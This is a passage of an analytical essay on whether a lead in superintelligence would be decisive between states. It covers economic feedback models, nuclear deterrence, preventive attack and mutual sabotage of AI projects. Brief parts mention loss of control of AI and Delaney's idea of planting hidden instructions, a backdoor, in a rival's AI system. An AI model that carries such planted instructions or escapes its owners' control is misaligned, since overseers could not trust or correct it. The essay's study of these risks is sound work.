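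## Models of whether a first lead grows, shrinks or can be used

A lead is decisive only if its owner can turn it into power in less time than rivals need to catch up. Suppose a state builds superintelligence two years before its closest rival, but then needs three years to design, manufacture and deploy the weapons that would make it dominant. Its lead will be gone before the weapons are ready. If it needs only six months, perhaps because it can become dominant by hacking alone, a two-year lead is enough.

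Rivals can stop the leader without matching its technology. A country that cannot build the leader's drones may still be able to hide its missiles from them. The leader therefore has to act before its rivals either copy the technology or find a way to counter it. It also has to be willing to act. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but never used them to dominate the Soviet Union.

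Faster research shortens all of these times, but not equally. An AI system might design a new missile in an afternoon, while building the factory to produce it still takes years. A state that is far ahead in designs may gain little from them if it has a smaller lead in factories.

### Leads in ideas and leads in years

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could let one AI project take over the world, even if AI improved without a sudden leap. He accepted Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

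Kokotajlo claimed that at several times in the past 300 years, a single country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and one ship of a new type could have beaten a whole fleet of the old. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been decisive. By the arithmetic that Aschenbrenner later used, a 3-year lead would be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead if it were 100 times faster. Technology projects often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would get far enough ahead at 30% or more.

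Naval battles are poor evidence about holding territory, but Kokotajlo also cites the colonial empires, in which small industrial countries ruled much larger populations. His argument is weaker on how a project would keep its lead. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, which would still depend on people and institutions. He also thought a leading laboratory could run on investors' money for years without selling anything that rivals could copy.

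Christiano objected that a project that refused to trade would lose access to everyone else's private discoveries and, in a booming economy, would soon be poor compared with projects that sold their products. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the boom to pay for a secret project. The two disagreed less about states than about companies, and Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

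A few months later Kokotajlo found that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries the leader has that its rival lacks. A lead in clock time is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position.

He compared two rivals to identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if both projects keep all their discoveries secret. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from this wind, the distance between the cars grows only slightly, and the second car covers it in much less time because both are moving much faster.

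To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a project makes or learns of 30 ideas a year, and that a lead of 900 ideas, or 30 years of progress, is decisive. Progress then becomes 10 times faster.

| | At 30 ideas a year | At 300 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | 900 ideas, or 30 years | 900 ideas, or 3 years |
| Actual lead if both rivals keep everything secret | 90 ideas, or 3 years | 900 ideas, or 3 years |
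| Actual lead if they share nearly everything | 90 ideas, or 3 years | About 100 ideas, or 4 months |

A lead that was far too small becomes decisive with complete secrecy, without getting any longer in years, but if progress is shared, the leader is about as far from dominance as before. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a project responsible for 30% of the relevant research would probably make enough private progress to gain a decisive advantage.

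Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that automated research turns even a small lead into an insurmountable one. When AI speeds up research on both sides, the leader's advantage in capability can grow enormously while the follower still reaches each milestone the same number of months later. The delay itself grows only if something, such as a shortage of chips, makes the follower take longer than the leader did to get from one milestone to the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns. A constant delay of one year could still be decisive if a century's worth of progress happened in a year, but the leader would have to use its advantage within that year.

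### When an economic lead feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two competing economies after AGI arrives. A country has a decisive economic advantage if its lead widens by itself and its rival can no longer restore the balance in any useful time. The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI systems are.
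- The deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use AI in their economies.
- The hardware gap is the difference in their capacity to run AI, which depends on chips, data centres and electricity.

While hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens once the leader's initial head start has faded:

growth of the technology gap = D × technology gap + L × deployment gap

growth of the deployment gap = F × technology gap + S × deployment gap

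D stands for diffusion and is normally negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology. A value of −0.15 would by itself halve the technology gap in about 4.6 years. S stands for saturation and is always negative, because the leader eventually runs out of new uses for AI while the follower catches up in adopting it. L stands for learning, the amount by which wider use improves the technology. F is the deployment feedback, the amount by which better technology increases use.

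If D is negative, the gaps grow without limit when

L × F > D × S.

The left side measures how strongly better AI leads to more use and more use leads to better AI. The right side measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. The table shows how the outcome depends on diffusion when L is 0.2, F is 0.1 and S is −0.2. Its last row assumes that the leader starts with twice the follower's income, that the leader's advantage consists equally of better technology and wider use, and that investment adjusts quickly.

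| | D = −0.15 | D = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning × deployment feedback | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Diffusion × saturation | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Long-run result | The gaps close | The gaps grow |
| Leader's income after 20 years | 1.5 times the follower's | 3.9 times the follower's |

Slower diffusion alone turns a temporary lead into a growing one. In the RAND game described earlier, a change like this would increase A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second. Both results take decades to develop. Even when the gap eventually closes, the feedbacks can make a lead last for a generation. With D at −0.15 and no feedbacks, the leader would be only about 2% richer than the follower after 20 years, whereas with them it is still about 50% richer.

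Scarce hardware might seem to help the follower, because the leader can't use its better AI widely without enough chips and electricity. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, learn from the additional use, and earn still more. If R is the rate at which extra income widens the hardware gap and H is the rate at which that gap closes by itself, the gaps grow when

L × R > D × (H + R).

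With L at 0.9, R at 0.1 and both D and H at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows even though the leader's technology diffuses quickly. Slow investment in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

The leader also pulls away if D is positive, whatever the other numbers are. A positive D represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI produces further improvements faster than the follower can copy them.

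### The simulations and what drives them

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. In about 21% of the runs the gaps eventually closed. In about 51% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's each year. In the rest, the gaps grew slowly, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

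| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, quick investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gaps closed. This is because feedbacks in the model's equations determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the head start affects only by how much. If the model is right, governments should worry less about the exact length of a lead than about whether anything is making it grow.

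The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew D evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases of a 100-fold gap. The leader became 100 times richer in roughly 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 5% of the runs without one. The 5% figure is more relevant to a reader who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, but it also depends on guesses, because Sytsma found no historical evidence for the values of L and F and let each vary from 0 to 1.

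The upper end of the range for D is also questionable. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. The leader's technology would then pull ahead by about 65% a year, which is 0.5 on the model's logarithmic scale. But the model uses 0.5 as the rate at which the logarithmic gap itself compounds. Technology that started twice as good as a rival's would be 256 times as good after 50 months, compared with 16 times as good under a steady gain of 65% a year. The most explosive runs therefore use much faster growth than the calculation supports.

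Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies and slows the leader's research and construction of new hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Share of 100-fold gaps avoided | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
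|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak to strong | Under 1% | 10% to 19% |

Earlier action worked better, but even strong denial that began early avoided only about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in intelligence-explosion runs. These results partly reflect how effective Sytsma assumes denial can be. Medium denial lowers D by 0.04, which seldom makes D negative when it can be as high as 0.5. The better results without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs.

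Several simplifications affect the conclusion. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and always stays under its owners' control, that allies do not pool their resources, and that institutions do not adapt. It also keeps the rate of diffusion constant however far behind the follower falls, although a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that if diffusion sped up in this way, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

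Even in the intelligence-explosion runs, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. That would give a rival a long time to prepare its defences, far longer than the months in which Aschenbrenner thinks a lead could become decisive. Sytsma does not claim that economic dominance brings military dominance.

### Disarming a nuclear power

A country that is a hundred times richer than its rival may still be unable to invade it. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in his chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Without an ally, it would once have been helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, because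 it could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army.

Fearon compares a pre-nuclear conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, even one with better drones or a larger economy.

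Superintelligence would therefore have to defeat nuclear retaliation, as Katzke and Futerman also argue. Aschenbrenner expects it to do so by destroying the weapons before launch or by intercepting them. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear the same.

Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming attack has to destroy almost all of an enemy's submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Suppose an enemy has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that no weapon survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% still leaves about a 10% risk that at least one survives. The attacker cannot know whether the true figure is 99% or 99.9%, because no one can rehearse the operation against a real enemy. More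 intelligence would improve simulations of the attack, but the attacker would still have to trust them.

Fearon also lists ways in which the weaker side could respond, most of which don't require AGI.

| Threat | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Better sensors find submarines and launchers | Build decoys, hide weapons, or move submarines to large inland lakes such as Superior or Baikal |
| Hackers disable the command system | Disconnect it more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
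| A missile shield stops every missile | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or bombs smuggled into cities beforehand |
| AI predicts the commanders' plans | Choose among several plans by tossing a coin in private |

Russia has already responded in this way to a much smaller threat. Its worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, and that a defender can always make the task harder by adding decoys.

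An attacker who disabled the command system might not need to find every weapon. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. He concedes he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He considers this fanciful, and adds that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such an AI.

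The argument is strongest for states that already have defences in place. The largest nuclear powers have spent decades preparing to survive a surprise attack, and they could add decoys and isolate their networks fairly quickly. New kinds of submarine or torpedo take much longer. If a rival's capability jumped within months and the rival kept this secret, the defender would have only the weapons and hiding places it had already prepared. A state with a small or poorly hidden arsenal would be in real danger. Fearon therefore limits his conclusion to states with well-prepared forces, and he acknowledges that the speed of their response would depend on politics and organization.

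A ruthless leader might also accept a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. Fearon doubts that a government would plan such an attack in peacetime, since few political gains would justify the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

Delays on the leader's side make a quick victory even harder and give the weaker side time to respond. Getting a new weapon into use takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree about costs and purposes. Fearon expects that the largest military benefits may go to whichever country reorganizes its defence industry best.

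A lead might matter more in a war for limited aims. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI that improves the targeting of ordinary missiles could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. In such a war, the leader would not need to destroy every nuclear weapon, and a delay of a few months in the defender's response could decide the outcome. Fearon still expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, since attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. The winner of a race would be left with an advantage in wars over marginal territory and against states without nuclear weapons. Governments might still compete hard for that advantage, though it falls well short of world domination.

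### Technologies without a winner

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written when GPT-4 was new, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that most technologies that changed the world never gave one country control of it. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity and Henry Ford from cars, but every developed country now has both. The United States has never designed its civilian car policy to win a "car race" against China, even though better car engineering might also improve tanks.

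Alexander treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. There is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys only half a city. When the United States built stealth bombers, by contrast, its rivals had somewhat less stealthy planes. He thinks AI is more like the bomber, so a country two years behind would have a slightly worse system and could improve it by stealing or copying. In his view, a race would matter only in a "hard takeoff", in which AI crosses some threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight.

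Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks such a leap would leave its builders too little time to learn to control the system, so people who believe in a hard takeoff have little reason to want to win one. He also thinks many people hold incompatible beliefs. They call AI an ordinary technology when someone warns of losing control, but treat it as a unique prize when someone proposes slowing down.

The inconsistency is real, but Alexander's two cases leave out a third that Kokotajlo describes, in which AI improves in small steps that come very quickly. A plane two years behind is slightly worse, whereas one thirty years behind may be useless in combat. If AI made thirty years' worth of progress in one year, a one-year lead could matter that much without AI crossing any threshold. The builders would also have more time to test each new system than in an overnight takeoff, though perhaps still too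 little.

His examples also show only that no single industrial country dominated the others. Industrial countries did dominate many that had not industrialized, as Kokotajlo's colonial cases illustrate. Several industrial powers advanced together and restrained one another, while countries much further behind had no such protection.

### When a leader should hold a weapon back

Blanken and Lepore (2011), in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, find that a state with a large lead should sometimes keep new technology in reserve and release it only to trump a rival's efforts. In their model, each state can introduce something new, match its rivals' level or withdraw from the contest, and it does not have to field the best technology it can build. Their idea of holding technology back develops "plunging", a concept that the British admiral Jackie Fisher had sketched only roughly.

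The possibility of imitation helps explain why this might work. Suppose a navy has 40 battleships and its rival has 20, and the navy's engineers know how to build a new type that would make all 60 obsolete. If the navy builds the new type at once, it loses its 20-ship advantage, and its rival sees that the design works and can start copying it. If it waits, it keeps that advantage and can still build the new type if the rival tries to overtake it. A leader with a small advantage in old ships has less to lose by moving first.

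Blanken (2017), in *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’*, applies the idea to American policy and argues that slower military research and development can help prevent the rise of dangerous rivals. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice, although both want the United States to stay ahead. They differ over how much a leader's progress helps its rivals. Holding back can preserve a lead if rivals learn mostly by watching what the leader deploys, but it gives them time to catch up if they are making the same discoveries independently.

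Holding back a technology makes more sense for a weapon than for a general AI system. A navy loses little by leaving a battleship design unbuilt, but a company that withholds its best AI loses revenue, and a government loses the research the system could have done. Either could use the system in secret and sell only weaker versions, so that rivals couldn't train on the best system's outputs. But a leader that waits needs to know how far ahead it is and how quickly it could deploy the technology. A leader that needs a year to field a weapon has waited too long if its rival is only six months from having one.

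## Sabotage and attack by rivals who are behind

A state that is losing a race can try to stop the leader from finishing instead of waiting for it to use its lead. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to keep a rival from gaining a new capability.

### Why a losing state might attack

The leader may promise to leave its rivals alone, but once it can dominate them, nobody can make it keep that promise. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) discusses one remedy, in which the United States would build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor system without the same rule. Delaney suspects that the United States would not want to restrict itself that much. The follower therefore has to weigh the risk of war now against the risk of domination later.

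Suppose, using invented numbers, that the follower counts domination as a loss of 1 and a major war as a loss of 2, and thinks an attack has a 10% chance of starting such a war. The expected loss from attacking is then 0.2. The expected benefit is the chance that the leader would otherwise achieve domination, multiplied by the fraction by which the attack would reduce that chance.

| Situation | Chance of domination without an attack | Share the attack removes | Benefit of attacking |
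|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is years from its goal | 10% | One half | 0.05 |
| The leader is close to its goal | 80% | One half | 0.40 |
| The leader is close, but the follower expects to copy its system in time | 20% | One half | 0.10 |
| The leader is close, but has hidden and protected its data centres | 80% | One fifth | 0.16 |

An attack is worth the risk only in the second row. Early on, the leader's project may fail, or the follower may still catch up. As the leader gets closer, both become less likely and the follower has less time to act. Katzke and Futerman point out that the attack has to come before superintelligence exists, because if the follower could still deter the leader afterwards, the leader's advantage was never decisive. The length of the lead matters here too, as the third row shows, because a follower that expects to have the same technology within months has much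 less reason to risk a war. In the last row, the follower has waited too long, and the leader can use the time to protect itself.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, provides a fuller framework. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an issue of a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the framework's four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The fourth matters because a state that expects to fight later gives up less by fighting now.

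Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The conditions that Clark quotes from their later version help explain why. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will stop short of a general war. The last condition is particularly hard to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

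The other main finding is that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats it. An attack to preserve a monopoly would come from the leader, which makes sense if AGI has already given the leader better weapons and removed its doubts about what the technology can do, whereas a follower has to act on a forecast. Some Americans proposed such a war against the Soviet Union while the United States alone had the atomic bomb. So a state that catches up slowly may be in more danger than one that catches up quickly, because the leader has longer to consider stopping it.

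Whether a rival attacks depends as much on its leaders' beliefs about AI as on the technology. Clark notes that explaining the potential of AGI to political leaders could make an attack more likely. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through armies and economies will think they have time to catch up, which gives them less reason to attack.

### A race that invites an attack

Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning against the case for racing. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and attacking its data centres or chip factories might be a rational response.

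They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find problems with each:

- Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide its progress. But a project this large would show up in its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
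- Its rivals might believe they could still win. But that requires a very close race, which leaves no spare time for safety work.

Theft of the research would end the American lead, but rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack. Better security can also make an attack easier, because gathering the work in one closely guarded place gives a bomber a single target.

Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might limit its strike to cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to contain the war that followed. They think these non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear strike seems less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

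Their argument is strong against someone who wants to race purely for self-defence, but weaker against a government that wants to dominate for its own sake, because such a government would be glad if its rivals failed to notice the danger. Rivals may well fail to notice it, since Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. The dilemma also leaves out a rival that cannot steal the technology and is unwilling to attack a nuclear power. Work by Burdette and Demelash suggests that such a rival is quite likely. Even so, the more decisive a secure lead seems, the more it provokes rivals, so advocates of racing who emphasize how much a lead would be worth also imply that gaining it would be more dangerous.

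### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear attacks.

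TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the proposal, gives the example of a Chinese laboratory about to build AI that improves itself. Even if China could control the system, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. China or Russia might do the same if the roles were reversed. The available measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. An attacker would start with covert sabotage to give the other side a chance to back down.

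The proposal is partly a forecast that such a stand-off will arise by default and partly a recommendation that governments make it more stable. For the proposal to work, a state has to detect a dangerous project and sabotage it effectively, and the conflict has to stay limited. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, affects the risk of escalation.

**Detection.** AI progress is gradual, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, a stage he expects to last for months and thinks spies could notice. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that waiting for fully automated research leaves a state almost no margin for error, and that a rival can approach the line in steps so small that no single one seems to justify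 an attack. An earlier line is hard to draw because AI improves across many skills at once, and developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because the threat depends on spotting violations and states would need the inspections to spot them.

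Vague red lines can still deter. Delaney observes that nobody has specified what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if nobody ever fired. An attacker could also show where its red line is by starting with minor sabotage. These points address the objection that the line is unclear, but not the worry that an intelligence explosion could be over before anyone notices it.

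Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and argue that AI sabotage lacks four of them and may lack the other three. One of the four is knowing who attacked you, since advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. This is only a partial objection to the proposal, because anonymous sabotage can still stop a project and may carry less risk of retaliation. But a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't threaten the attacker in return, and it might retaliate against the wrong country.

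**Effectiveness.** Abecassis thinks sabotage would only cause delays. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they could notice a problem and return to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Missiles would also reach too few targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

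A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, stresses that large AI projects still need enormous concentrations of computing power, which states can find and cripple. The commenter also counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it shrinks the gap between the two sides. Delaney adds that an attacker could make the owner of a system afraid to use it for military purposes by planting hidden instructions in it, or just by claiming to have done so.

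The value of a delay depends on the length of the lead. A six-month delay may be enough for an attacker six months behind to draw level, but it achieves little against a rival three years ahead. Abecassis is right that a postponement alone may not deter a government that hopes to dominate the world, but it might still satisfy a follower that is close behind. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and doubted that so small a gap would lead to domination. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that fully automated research could turn a gap of months into a decisive one. If so, the delay has to come before the intelligence explosion starts.

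**Limited escalation.** In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, the saboteur attacks first, so its victim can threaten to retaliate and may deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney say that the United States declared in a 2018 policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favourable to deterrence because it slows both sides. But they warn that if laboratories became good enough at stopping covert sabotage, the arrangement would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable.

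Advice conflicts on whether AI projects should stay vulnerable to attack. Supporters of MAIM want them to. Delaney suggests that these supporters might put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and accept imperfect computer security. Burdette and Demelash recommend scattering and hardening data centres to make an attack harder and therefore less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience, together with defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Resilience makes war less likely if the main danger is a mistaken or hasty attack, but it also removes one of the few ways to stop a reckless front-runner.

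Delaney, who had helped to write one of the sceptical articles, later estimated the odds that the whole arrangement would work. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, and raising each number to 80% would double it. Still, it shows that a reader can find each step more likely than not and expect the whole arrangement to fail.

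An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how a state that fears defeat might release its own unfinished and unsafe system first instead of attacking its rival. The article assumes that the winner's monopoly would be almost permanent. If the monopoly were shorter, the state that is behind would have less to gain from this gamble.

### When both sides sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage itself rare. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) instead finds an equilibrium in which the United States and China sabotage each other. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate.

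The left-hand column below shows invented payoffs for such a game. A country does better by sabotaging its rival, whether the rival is peaceful (6 versus 5) or is also a saboteur (2 versus 1). In the right-hand column, both countries also lose 1.5 points if either one sabotages the other, because hidden and hurried projects cause more accidents and misuse.

| | No shared danger | Shared danger costs each country 1.5 |
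|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one sabotages | Saboteur 6, victim 1 | Saboteur 4.5, victim −0.5 |
| Both sabotage | 2 each | 0.5 each |

The shared danger has turned the game into a trust dilemma. A country now does better to leave a peaceful rival alone (a payoff of 5 versus 4.5), but mutual sabotage is still stable because a country that stops alone gets −0.5 instead of 0.5.

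Root first introduces "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, then lets the countries play repeatedly, then allows pre-emptive strikes. Each change strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

The effect of repetition is surprising, because repetition helped countries hold back in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But it helped there only because each country could notice cheating and punish it, whereas the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did the damage, or even that anyone did.

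Abecassis describes a similar pattern in the role-playing exercises he has seen. American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. The exercises illustrate how mutual sabotage could slow both countries without changing who is ahead, though a handful of them can't show what governments would do.

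### Whether faster development would be safer

In the first essay of Kreps and colleagues, the RAND collection that also contains Fearon's chapter on nuclear deterrence, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AGI should come quickly. She thinks the main danger is the long period before it arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have built or intend to do. Missiles can be seen and counted, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing centres. States that can't judge a rival's capability assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

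Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction, and to find hidden risks in their own plans. If several countries' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread one another. She wants separate systems that share some methods and standards, rather than a single world system.

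Whether a shorter period of danger is better depends on how much haste raises the annual risk. With a 2% annual chance of war, the total risk over twenty years is about 33%. If faster development cuts the period to five years and doubles the annual risk to 4%, the total falls to 18%. If it instead raises the annual risk to 10%, the total is 41%, so Kreps's argument holds only if the increase is modest.

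Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest it would not be, since leaders who expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage are the most likely to attack. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Kreps, expects fast competition to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's historical example also fits her argument poorly, because the crises she mentions happened after the atomic bomb arrived, most of them after both sides had it. The arrival of a technology therefore does not necessarily end the uncertainty about it.

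Her proposal also assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and use of computing power. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. States have the most reason to keep secrets when they are racing for a decisive advantage. Moving quickly might steady relations if states were really open with one another, but otherwise it gives rivals less time to find out what is happening.

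### What happened to nuclear programmes

No state is known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it from building AGI. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In 2010 Kreps and another political scientist, Matthew Fuhrmann, published a dataset of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. The cases range from Allied raids during the Second World War to American plans to stop China before its first nuclear test in 1964. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if they had fought it before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy differed greatly from their own. This supports the idea that fear of a particular rival matters as well as fear of the weapon. The dataset leaves out attacks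 on nuclear powers, so it provides little evidence about them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites three sabotage campaigns as precedents for a stand-off over AI: the Allied effort against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states will use covert means against a project they fear. Success is less certain, since North Korea built a nuclear arsenal anyway.

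In the best-known open attack, on 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The raid ended any chance of making plutonium for a bomb there, but it is much less clear whether it delayed the Iraqi programme as a whole. French and international supervision would have made it difficult to use the reactor for weapons, and after the raid Iraq put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium. That effort had not produced a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War and later inspections ended it.

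Osirak is a poor guide to what China or the United States would dare to do, because Israel did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 is also a poor guide, because it happened during Iran's conflict with the United States. It shows that data centres are already targets in wartime, but not that a state would start a war to destroy them. Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is more relevant, because a government whose AI data centres were attacked could similarly move the work to smaller or underground sites, which a rival would find harder to monitor or hit again.

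## The atomic and hydrogen bombs as a test case

Both sides of the debate over AI cite the atomic bomb more than any other weapon. The United States built it first and had a monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. People who favour racing ask what would have happened if Nazi Germany had built it first. Sceptics answer that Germany was barely trying to build one, and that the American monopoly was short and did not lead to world domination.

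### A race against a programme that had stalled

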